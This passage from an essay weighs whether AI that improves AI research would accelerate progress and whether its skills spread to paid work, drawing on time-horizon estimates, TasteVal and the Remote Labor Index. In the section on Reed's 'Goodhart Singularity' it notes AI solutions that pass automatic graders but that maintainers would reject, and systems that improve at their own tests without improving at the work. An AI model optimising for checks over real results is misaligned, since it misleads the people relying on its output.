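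Most published data track X. Time horizons, for example, describe finished models, whose developers also had more money and chips each year. If each generation were improving the next by more, one would expect the doubling time of time horizons to keep falling. It was about seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR estimated it at 89 days (2.9 months) for models released since 2024, so the later estimate of 3.6 months, reported in November, does not indicate further acceleration. However, the two estimates use different tasks, and public models may lag behind what companies use internally.

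*TasteVal* and METR's trial come closer to measuring how good an AI is at improving AI, because they hold the task fixed and change the AI that does the research. Newer AIs did better in both, but neither study measures how much better a successor those AIs would build. To measure that, a company could give three successive AIs the same starting model, the same compute and the same amount of human help, and compare the models they produce. It would then have to repeat the test from a more advanced starting model, where the remaining improvements are harder to find.

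### Whether the gains spread

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a useful measure of breadth. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent.

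Over those thirteen months, a quantity that doubled every 3.6 months would have grown about twelvefold, while the index rose more than sixteenfold. These figures don't show that research ability and cross-domain ability rise together at about the same rate. The growth rates aren't comparable, because time horizons have no upper limit and a score of 41.3 percent can't triple. Any two abilities that improve over the same year will also appear to rise together, whatever the cause, as release dates showed for benchmark scores.

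The comparison rules out the possibility that AI has become much better at research without improving at paid work in other fields. It can't show that better research ability caused the improvement in freelance work, because companies also train their models directly for professional tasks. The controlled training studies found only small and unpredictable gains in subjects unrelated to the training.

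Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the best experts in *TasteVal*, but it met the professional standard on only about 21 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A model can therefore be superhuman at an important part of AI research and still fall short of a professional on most of these projects. The two benchmarks use different standards, since a freelance project fails if any part of it is poor, but the gap should have been smaller if the two abilities were strongly linked.

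Epoch AI found a similar limit when it looked for an acceleration in AI progress. The three measures on which progress had sped up mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress may not have sped up on tasks with answers that are harder to check.

Forecasters also distinguish between skill at AI research and the ability to do all white-collar work. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, but give only a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. METR's estimate for Anthropic influenced them more than any other source. That estimate is direct evidence about the speed of research, so the forecast about white-collar work also depends on assuming that a superhuman researcher could quickly master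 everything else.

### Whether other skills need contact with the real world

Reed (2026) rejects that assumption in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He thinks AI systems get good at whatever they can practice, rather than acquiring abilities by accumulating "a singular g", and that AI companies lack the data to let them practice most kinds of work. Programming is an exception because code is text, so the internet contains the work itself. For negotiating or running a company, the internet contains mostly descriptions and advice, and training on those is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

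Learning more from each example wouldn't help an AI that had no examples to learn from. Reed also doesn't think that companies can simulate the missing practice. A simulation needs a way to recognize success, which is difficult even in programming. On one popular benchmark, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. In a market, the information may not exist until customers make their choices. An isolated data center would therefore keep improving at its own tests without getting much better at the work. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

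One can reply that AI needs only to learn new trades quickly, not to know them all before it is used outside the data center. People start unfamiliar jobs without a large set of examples and become useful within months. Automated researchers could look for learning methods that work this well, and AI agents can already work out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. Reed anticipates this reply and doubts that researchers could tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems. But a varied set needn't include every trade. Companies can test methods on software, mathematics, science and their customers' work, though nobody knows whether a method that learns quickly in all of those would also do so in sales or diplomacy.

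AI companies are also connected to the rest of the economy. Genewein and colleagues think companies may overcome a shortage of good data fairly smoothly by training models on data that AI systems generate as they act in simulations and in the real world. Copies of a model could gather this data in thousands of workplaces at once and pool it. The rapid rise in the Remote Labor Index suggests that skill at paid work can grow quickly, although Reed could answer that the index rose because companies paid for practice at such work.

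Running many copies of an AI in parallel provides more experience but doesn't make feedback arrive sooner. A thousand copies, each running a restaurant, would gain a thousand years of experience in one year, but would still have to wait the year to learn which restaurants survived. So even an excellent learner could need years in fields with slow feedback, such as drug development, unless it found a reliable way to predict the results of clinical trials.
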